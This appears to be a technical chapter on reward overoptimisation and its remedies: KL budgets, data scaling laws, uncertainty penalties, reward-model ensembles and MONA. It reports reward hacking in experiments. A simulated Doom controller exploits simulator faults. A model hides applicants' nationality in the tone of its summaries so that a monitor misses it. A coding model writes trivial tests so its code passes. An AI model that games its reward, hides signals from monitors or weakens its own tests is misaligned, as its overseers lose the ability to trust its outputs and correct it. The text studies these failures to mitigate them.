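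More training data for the proxy also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same 2,000 four times didn't. The researchers couldn't find a simple rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data.

A 6-billion-parameter upstream module started with a better gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that the budget depends mainly on the scorer, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, which theirs were not.

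### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have. At any given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, widening the gap between the two. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

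The strength of a penalty is also an awkward way to set a budget. Suppose the proxy score grows as $a\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the KL divergence, which is roughly what happened at larger distances in their experiments. If each nat costs $\lambda$, training settles where another nat earns exactly what it costs:

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt K}=\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=\left(\frac{a}{2\lambda}\right)^2.$$

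With $a=1$, a penalty of 0.11 per nat allows about 21 nats, and doubling it to 0.22 allows only about 5. The distance a given penalty allows also depends on the scorer's scale. So it's easier to choose a target KL and adjust the penalty during training to stay near it, which Kwa and colleagues describe as common practice.

A strong penalty can also hold back useful learning. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, when each question had its own wrong answer, a penalty of strength 0.3 stopped training from making those answers rarer and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of right and wrong answers, which helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise produce.

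Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty. They warn that doing so with a reward model or a language-model judge risks exploitation. Their alternative doesn't restrict distance. If $J$ is the module's average proxy score and $\phi$ its weights, training maximises

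$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. This favours places where the score changes slowly as the weights change. The researchers argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in formatting can change the score sharply even though the answer is no better. In their experiments with a reward model, rule-based mathematics rewards and a language-model judge, this method outperformed a KL penalty. But their argument doesn't cover a scorer that is wrong over a broad, flat region. A judge that accepts the same empty reply on nearly every question may be such a scorer.

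### How much optimisation the data support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide the missing rule for data. Let $M$ now be the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and $K$ the KL budget. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}.$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\ln M$ sets the limit. Further optimisation can still help if $K$ is smaller, but if $\ln M$ is smaller, the scorer doesn't have enough information to guide it.

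Their proof uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting module's choice among the relevant answers does not depend on their true scores.

The proof begins with the limit from the KL budget. A module that has moved only a little from its starting point can't choose the best answers much more often than before. A standard inequality relating averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them shows that, for any $t>0$, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

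$$\Delta\le\frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it becomes $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains the square root in the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues found.

The limit from the data comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. Even a perfect ranking of the compared answers could do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, whose expected advantage is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Since both limits apply,

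$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues then show that the following method comes close to this bound. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks all the answers. For a new prompt, it draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random and chooses the highest-ranked. This uses at most $K$ nats, and the gain is within a constant factor of the bound. The result has the same form when the comparisons contain random errors, but the constant then depends on how noisy they are.

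The bound suggests an optimisation budget of about $\ln(pM)$, so doubling the data adds only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats. If $p$ is close to 1, going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 3%, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

The researchers tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. They then tested several formulas of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ on ten versions of the smallest proxy, measuring the fit by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit.

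| Formula for the gain | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weak evidence for the square root. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the researchers added noise to the smallest proxy's labels. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage.

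The experiments also support the 0.7-nat rule less directly than the law itself, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not apply to someone who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. They tested only selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so 0.7 nats may not be the right increment there.

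The theorem doesn't explain why the true score eventually falls, either. The proof uses an ideal scorer that gives each answer its expected true score, based on the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a scorer makes the gain in expected true score level off, but never decline. Real scorers can also give high scores to poor answers that are unlike anything in their training data.

### Choosing a budget and a stopping point

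A developer can estimate the laws' constants only by measuring some true outcomes, so the laws are most useful for planning. Suppose the tax pipeline's reward comes from a frozen judge that rates how sound the advice is. The developer can start by sampling advice from the untrained module, having the judge score it and asking tax experts to grade part of the sample.

This sample can predict the whole best-of-$n$ curve. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert each proxy score into a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. If $v(u)$ is the average true score at that percentile, the expected true score of the best of $n$ is

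$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Their method, HedgeTune, finds the $n$ at which this stops rising. For large $n$, nearly all the weight is on the highest percentiles, so the experts should mark more of the top-scoring advice than a random sample would include, and the calculation then has to correct for the oversampling. A random sample of 1,000 would have only about ten pieces of advice in the top 1%, too few to predict what happens when $n$ is 100.

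In best-of-$n$, the true score has at most one turning point as $n$ grows if $v(u)$ itself changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true score, which is too general. In the earlier example with 1 faulty output in 1,000, the winner's true value rises, falls and rises again once there are billions of outputs to choose from, even if true values are capped at 10. If $v(u)$ changes direction more than once, a curve that is still rising in the calibration sample may turn down later.

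A softer rule chooses outputs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$, so it relies less on the single highest score. Khalaf and colleagues found that it raised the true score by about 10% over best-of-$n$ in a synthetic test where the proxy's scores were wrong for its top 5% of answers. The benefit was smaller in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, with 75 candidate actions, no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations across all the types of scoring error it tested.

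For reinforcement learning, the developer needs to do a short pilot run and measure the true outcome at several distances. Suppose the true score has risen by 1.00 at 1 nat and by 1.45 at 4 nats. At 1 nat, $d=1$ and $\ln d=0$, so $\alpha=1.00$. At 4 nats, $d=2$, and solving $2(1-\beta\ln2)=1.45$ gives $\beta\approx0.40$ and a peak at about 21 nats. If the second measurement were 1.40 instead, the predicted peak would be at about 14 nats, so two measurements are not enough. The developer should also check that the formula fits, since it comes from experiments with one algorithm and one family of models.

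Because of this uncertainty, it makes sense to set the budget well below the predicted peak. If the estimate is right, stopping at half the peak's KL still achieves more than 90% of the gain in both worked examples. The developer also has to check the units, because the laws use the KL of a whole output, while training software often reports an average per token. An average of 0.05 nats per token over 400 tokens is 20 nats for the whole output.

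If the developer retrains the judge on twice as many comparisons, the data law suggests adding about 0.7 nats to a best-of-$n$ budget. The developer can't use the law to set the original budget, because $p$ is unknown. With 300,000 comparisons, $\ln(pM)$ is 12.6 if $p=1$ but 5.7 if $p=0.001$.

The budget should be an upper limit, and the developer should stop sooner if the true outcome worsens. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after $k$ consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best earlier version. In simulations that assumed independent, normally distributed measurement errors, this rule stopped 1.5% of healthy runs too soon. Errors in real evaluations may not meet those assumptions.

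Choosing $k$ trades false alarms against delay. If the true outcome is flat and the errors are independent, four checks in a row will show three declines one time in 24. Stopping then does little harm, but similar noise could end a run that is still slowly improving. Waiting for more declines makes this less likely but lets real damage continue for longer. If the best earlier version is saved, the delay mainly wastes computation.

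The best version's measured score will tend to be too high, because the developer chose it partly due to errors that happened to raise its score. A final test therefore needs new tax profiles and expert marks that the developer didn't use to choose the version or the stopping point.

### What a KL budget can't detect

The gold scores in both sets of experiments come from a model rather than from people. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up captures the difference between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the difference between those labels and what people want. If both models overrate long answers, for example, the gold score can keep rising as the answers become worse for readers. Aouad and colleagues did not test their law with human preferences either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating a finished system with held-out human judgements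 and adversarial prompts, however high its score.

A KL budget, like a KL penalty, limits useful and harmful changes alike. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase KL without affecting either score, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its proxy score rose and the reported KL stayed below 0.01. If that figure is an average per token, the KL for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, which is still a small budget. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

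Training can raise the average proxy score with even less KL divergence by making a rare, very high-scoring output more common. If the starting module writes an output with probability $q$ and training raises its share to a small fraction $f$ that is still much larger than $q$, the KL divergence is roughly $f\ln(f/q)$. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 1% of all outputs adds only about 0.09 nats. If that output scores 1,000 points more than usual, the average proxy score rises by 10. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, a module can reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence close to zero and no true gain.

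Limiting the scorer's range prevents that extreme case, but not ordinary exploitation. Before training, a module in Lyu and colleagues' experiments claimed in 2.16% of its responses that an advanced method had confirmed its answer. Making that claim in every response needs a KL of only $\ln(1/0.0216)$, or about 3.8 nats. The module could therefore abandon the task completely without exceeding either of the budgets in the worked examples.

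A KL budget is most useful against gibberish that the starting module would almost never write. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that would maximise the score from the Starling reward model. A chat model was so unlikely to produce the best one that using it in 1% of outputs would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. A KL budget is least useful against plausible phrases that the module already writes, which are the ones that measuring exposure is best able to find.

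## Penalising outputs on which the frozen component is unreliable

A KL budget limits how much the upstream module can change, regardless of whether the frozen component is accurate on the module's new outputs. Another remedy leaves the component frozen and lowers the reward for outputs on which it is likely to be wrong. The module can then change a lot, as long as the component is reliable on the outputs it produces.

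Much of the work on this idea concerns frozen simulators, which are often unreliable in situations that their training data don't cover.

### Monsters that wouldn't fire

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller with only 1,088 weights to play a scene from the video game Doom entirely inside a learned copy of the game. The player must dodge fireballs from monsters across the room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Before training the controller, the researchers built the copy from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.

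In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by how it moved. This doesn't work in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because its input included the simulator's hidden state, the numbers the simulator uses to track the game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to a game engine's internal memory.

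The controller could benefit from another fault in the simulator without any skill. The simulator assigned probabilities to several possible next moments and drew one at random, and a setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was. At a temperature of 0.1, it never drew one in which a monster fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any behaviour therefore earned a near-perfect score, and the controller had no reason to learn to dodge.

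The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them on 100 real games each.

| Simulator temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averaged 210 in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than random.

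Raising the temperature helped partly because the monsters started firing again. It also made tricks less dependable, since the same movement no longer always had the same effect, so the controller had to learn to dodge in ways that worked across many variations. But with too much randomness, fireballs flew erratically and the controller sometimes died for no visible reason, which made learning harder. Play was still more consistent at the highest temperature, 1.30, where the standard deviation of the real scores was 139, compared with 556 at 1.15.

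Raising the temperature makes the whole simulator harder, including the parts that were already accurate. A more precise method would penalise the module only where the simulator is likely to be wrong.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed such a method for modules that learn only from recorded data. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\epsilon(s,a)$ is an estimate of the simulator's error there, the module trains on

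$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\epsilon(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

The justification starts from the difference between simulated and real rewards. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the total reward that behaviour $\pi$ would earn in the real environment and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ the total in the simulator. Both totals multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The difference builds up step by step along the simulated run:

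$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[G(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $G$ is how much more real reward the module would get, on average, by continuing from the next situation the simulator predicts than from the one that would actually follow. If $\lambda\epsilon$ is at least $\gamma|G|$ at every step, the penalties add up to at least the amount by which the simulator overestimates the total reward. The penalised total then can't exceed the real total, whatever the module does.

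Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained behaviour $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\left[\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]\right].$$

The module does nearly as well as the best behaviour that stays where the simulator's estimated error is small. It should therefore do about as well as whoever produced the records, because the simulator is usually accurate on what they did.

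These results hold only if $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the simulator's error, which nobody can check in situations missing from the recorded data. In practice, the researchers train seven networks and keep the five that best predict held-out data. Each network predicts a mean outcome and a standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is the largest of the five standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee.

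They also tested ensemble disagreement, which compares the networks' average predictions $\mu_i$ with the mean $\bar\mu$ of those predictions:

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\max_i\lVert\mu_i(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\rVert.$$

Where there is plenty of data, separately trained networks usually agree. Elsewhere, their predictions tend to diverge.

The next table shows the average total reward in four tasks with simulated robots. The data for the last two tasks came from robots learning to run straight ahead, so the module had to learn something the data didn't demonstrate.

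| Task | No penalty | Largest standard deviation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 |
| Walker, walking | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 |
| Cheetah, jumping while running | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 |
| Ant, running at a 30° angle | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 |

The penalty made no difference to the running cheetah, but the module needed it to succeed at both new tasks. With the penalty, the module could still do more than copy the records. It outscored the best recorded runs, which would have earned 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for running at an angle. Without the penalty, the jumping cheetah's results had a standard deviation of 5,625 across training runs.

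The penalty can steer a module away from outputs where the frozen component predicts badly, but it can't add knowledge the component lacks. When the ant had to run at 60° instead of 30°, the penalised module scored 841 on average, while the best recorded run would have scored 1,954.

MOReL, a method from the same period, ends a simulated run once uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a penalty because it lets the module take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar situations. They also keep simulated runs short, mostly one or five steps from a recorded situation, so errors have less time to accumulate.

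### Building caution into the model

Developers can also make a model cautious before they freeze it. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, did this for the design problem that Kim and colleagues describe, in which a search moves uphill on a frozen model's predictions. Instead of only fitting the model $f$ to past designs $x$ and their measured values $y$, they minimise

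$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right]+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[f(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[f(x)\right]\right).$$

$D$ is the set of past designs, and $\mu$ is the set of designs that a search reaches by taking 50 uphill steps from them. The term with $\mu$ lowers the model's predictions for the designs in $\mu$. The last term raises its predictions for past designs, because otherwise the model would underrate those too. Training repeats the search as the model changes, so it keeps finding designs that the model may overrate and lowers its predictions for them.

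The researchers then freeze the model and run the real search for the same 50 steps, so the search stays in the region where training has made the model's predictions conservative.

The researchers tested the method on seven tasks, which included designing proteins, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers recorded the true value of the best one. The normalised average was 0.985 with the conservative model and 0.750 with an ordinary model. Using the mean of several ordinary models' predictions gave 0.852, and using the minimum gave 0.829. In some tasks, the search with an ordinary model found good designs but moved on to worse ones if it continued, while the results with the conservative model stayed high.

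A conservative model can also miss real improvements. For superconductors, the median design scored 0.386 with the conservative model, slightly below the best design in the data (0.399), and 0.476 with the ordinary model. For the body of a four-legged robot, the conservative model did better, with a median design score of 0.519 against 0.134.

### Using several reward models

The same idea applies to frozen scorers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models instead of one. If $R_i(a)$ is model $i$'s score for answer $a$ and there are $k$ models, the combined score can be the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

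$$\bar R(a)=\frac1k\sum_i R_i(a),\qquad \min_i R_i(a),\qquad \bar R(a)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(R_i(a)-\bar R(a)\right)^2.$$

Suppose all five models give a decent answer 2 points. A bad answer gets 1 point from four of them and 9 from the fifth, which has a flaw. The bad answer's mean is 2.6, so averaging favours it. Taking the minimum favours the decent answer, because the bad answer's minimum is 1. The disagreement penalty does too, because the bad answer's variance is 10.24, which lowers its score to −2.52 with $\lambda=0.5$.

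Using the minimum can be too cautious. An excellent answer that gets 9 from four models and a mistaken 1 from the fifth also has a minimum of 1, so it loses to the decent answer. With the disagreement penalty, the excellent answer scores 2.28 and narrowly wins.

A much larger gold model again took the place of people in the experiments. With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. The improvement reached about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum score or penalising disagreement didn't.

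Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum and penalising disagreement both reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

### When every model makes the same mistake

These methods work only if the models make different mistakes. If all five give the bad answer 9 points, the mean and the minimum are both 9 and the variance is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ lowers its score.

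An ensemble gives more protection when its members' errors overlap less. Suppose five judges each accept an empty reply on 15% of questions, and the reward requires all five to accept. The empty reply succeeds on about 1 question in 13,000 if the judges' errors are independent, but on 15% of questions, the same as with a single judge, if they all err on the same ones.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single ones, but several kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the models made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

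This makes the strong results of Coste and colleagues less reassuring, because their five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the data and in the initial weights of the part that outputs the score. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the test also couldn't reveal mistakes in the gold model, which all five reward models could learn.

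Training separate models is expensive, so some researchers let the members share most of their weights. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers reached about the same gold score as three separate models. But sharing weights probably makes shared errors more likely. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adapters resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layers. (In the reference game, too, averaging helped with separately trained listeners but not with variants of one listener.)

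Simulators have the same weakness. Five networks trained on driving records that include no skids on ice may all predict that a car on ice will turn normally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if one behaviour scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible behaviours is large. Training may never find such a pair, so the theorem doesn't imply that every simulator will ruin a module. The paper also derives a horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation can be avoided, which gives some theoretical support to keeping simulated runs short.

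### Repairing the simulator

A penalty leaves the simulator's errors in place and discourages the module from going near them, even if the best behaviour lies beyond them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues for correcting the errors, and points out that people can often recognise an impossible event even if they couldn't demonstrate the right behaviour. Someone who can't drive a robot through a maze can still see that it shouldn't pass through a wall.

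Their method shows a rater two short simulated events and asks which is more realistic. It's important not to ask which is more successful, because a rater might prefer the robot that took a shortcut through the wall. If the simulator gives events $A$ and $B$ probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the method treats

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

as the simulator's prediction of the rater's choice. Suppose the simulator gives the robot a 60% chance of passing through the wall and a 20% chance of stopping. It then predicts that the rater will choose stopping only 25% of the time. When the rater does choose it, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through.

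RENEW directs most of its questions to situations where an ensemble of simulators disagrees. With 1,600 answers, prediction accuracy in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from random situations. In a 20-by-20 maze, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% with random situations. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW's questions improved the simulator, while a larger number of randomly chosen questions made it worse.

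The evidence is promising but early. A program that knew the true rules answered the questions, so the results don't include human mistakes. The experiments measured the simulator's accuracy, not whether a module trained in it performed better. Each comparison also provides little information. Without targeted questions, learning a simulator from scratch took around a million comparisons to match about a thousand real observations. And because RENEW selects questions on which the ensemble's members disagree, it's likely to miss an error they all share.

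### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra reward the module needs to earn to justify a given amount of uncertainty. Suppose five judges give one piece of tax advice an average of 6 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation, the second wins as long as

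$$9-3\lambda>6-0.5\lambda,$$

which means $\lambda<1.2$. If the second piece of advice really is better, a higher weight discards a good idea. If the judges have overrated it by more than 3 points, a lower weight rewards a bad one.

The right penalty weight can't be determined from the simulated reward. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained the controller of a four-legged robot in a learned simulator with several penalty weights, then tested it in a conventional physics simulator, which stood in for reality. A larger weight lowered the reward in the learned simulator but brought it closer to the actual reward.

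That drop is what one should expect. Let $R_1$ and $E_1$ be the total simulated reward and total uncertainty of the best behaviour under weight $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $E_2$ those under a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each behaviour is the best under its own weight, so

$$R_1-\lambda_1E_1\ge R_2-\lambda_1E_2,\qquad R_2-\lambda_2E_2\ge R_1-\lambda_2E_1.$$

Adding these gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(E_1-E_2)\ge0$, so the larger weight can't increase uncertainty. The left-hand inequality then gives $R_1\ge R_2$, so it can't increase the simulated reward either. Simulated reward can therefore fall whether the penalty is removing exploitation or suppressing good behaviour.

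The gap between simulated and actual reward isn't a safe guide either, because it would narrow if the simulated reward fell and the actual reward stayed the same. A module that only repeats familiar behaviour may have almost no gap and be of little use. The developer should choose the penalty weight that gives the best actual outcome.

The general form of MOPO's proof gives a starting value for $\lambda$, but probably a very cautious one. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ bounding the error in the simulator's predicted probabilities, $\lambda$ is 99. The weight is so large because a single wrong prediction could lose the module all its later reward. Yu and colleagues instead treat the weight as a setting to tune, which should be larger if $\epsilon$ underestimates the error and smaller if it overestimates it. For most of their standard benchmark tasks, they tried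 weights of 1 and 5 and reported whichever gave the best final performance. A developer can only choose this way if they can test in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber also used real games to see which temperature worked best.

Some methods need less tuning. Taking the minimum over several models leaves no weight to tune. Trabucco and colleagues put the models' outputs on a common scale and limit how far the average prediction for designs found by the search can exceed the average for past designs. Training then adjusts $\alpha$ to respect that limit. A limit of 0.5 worked for all their tasks with continuous designs, and 2.0 worked for all those with discrete designs such as DNA sequences. Coste and colleagues got their best results for best-of-$n$ with $\lambda=0.5$ and report that many other reasonable values also worked.

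For the tax pipeline, a developer could calibrate the weight by having experts mark a modest sample of advice. The sample should include advice from short pilot runs, because the untrained module may not yet produce the advice that the judges overrate. Suppose the judges overrate advice by 1.5 points on average when their standard deviation is 1, and by 3 points when it is 2. A weight of 1.5 on the standard deviation would then cancel the average overrating. The developer could train with weights of 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 3, have experts mark new advice from each run, and keep the weight whose advice gets the best marks.

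If the experts still find badly overrated advice at the highest weight, the judges probably agree on it. Raising the weight further would then mostly discourage advice the judges disagree about, some of which may be good. The developer would do better to add a judge from a different model family or correct the existing ones.

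## Rewarding the module without using the downstream result

A penalty on unreliable outputs reduces the reward for exploiting a frozen component, but the upstream module's reward still depends on how that component responds. A more radical remedy is to stop basing the reward on downstream results. Training then no longer reinforces manipulating the frozen component, even if that would be easy. The module still needs another signal that rewards useful outputs, and finding one is difficult.

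### What training credits to an early step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind, whose name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They consider an agent that acts in several steps and earns a reward $r_i$ at step $i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step $i$ with

$$r_i+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j,$$

which is its own reward plus all later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$. In the tax pipeline, freezing the larger model fixes its response to each piece of advice, but the checker's mark stays in the sum. If an odd phrase leads the model to write a wrong answer that the checker passes, training credits the phrase.

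MONA removes the later rewards and credits the action with

$$r^I_i+r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule. Training ignores later rewards, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The overseer must not base the approval on what happened after the action, because that would bring the later rewards back into training.

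Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning can gain by controlling any later state or reward, while an agent under MONA can gain only by controlling the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action. MONA therefore removes the incentive for exploits that need several steps, such as preparing a trick now that earns reward later. But a single output that fools the overseer still earns reward, and the proof doesn't cover a model that exploits the system because of habits it acquired before this training.

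### Hiding an applicant's nationality

Their most relevant experiment tests whether an early step can pass hidden information to a later one. They generated loan applications in which the label was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. Accepting only applicants whose income exceeded their expenses matched the label just 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first summarised the application, and a frozen monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Gemini then made a decision from the summary alone, earning 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise. Without using nationality, Gemini could earn at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$ on average.

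In five runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. In five runs with MONA, it scored about 0.4. Changing each applicant's nationality while keeping everything else the same, including the label, sharply lowered the reward of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but did not change the MONA model's reward.

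The tone of the conventionally trained model's summaries contained a hidden signal of nationality. When a Welsh teacher had $355 left after a year's expenses, the summary was positive and cited her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary was negative and emphasized that she had very little disposable income.

The model's incentive to pass on nationality came from the reward for the final decision. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the model to hide it. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

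### Why freezing the decision-maker didn't help

In those runs, the same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions, so the two steps could adapt to each other. Farquhar and colleagues found that freezing the decision-maker doesn't solve the problem. They trained the summary-writer with MONA, but computed its approval by having a frozen model make a decision based on each summary and scoring that decision. The summary-writer quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

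Freezing the model prevented the two steps from developing a code together. But the tone of a summary already influenced the frozen model, and the summary-writer still earned reward for exploiting this. Freezing a component therefore doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate it.

It may also be easier to exploit a frozen model's existing habits than to exploit a partner that is still learning. The researchers gave summaries from ordinary training to a frozen copy of Gemini. Early in training, the frozen copy's decisions earned nearly as much reward as those of the model in training, so the summaries must have relied largely on habits Gemini already had. The gap widened later, as training produced a code between the two steps that the frozen copy read less well.

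An incentive doesn't guarantee that a module will find an exploit. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents sometimes tried this and earned more, but never settled on it. The researchers blame this on the difficulty of training two agents over long runs, so the result is only weak evidence that the incentive was harmless.

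### What fills the gap when later rewards disappear

Another experiment shows how much depends on the approval. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A language model rated the tests for correctness, but this rating counted only a tenth as much toward the reward as the share of tests the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, easier tests that raised this share from 60% to 100% would add 0.4 to the reward, while the worst possible rating would subtract only 0.1.

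After about 500 training steps, the conventionally trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on those tests. The results were consistent across ten runs with each method. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

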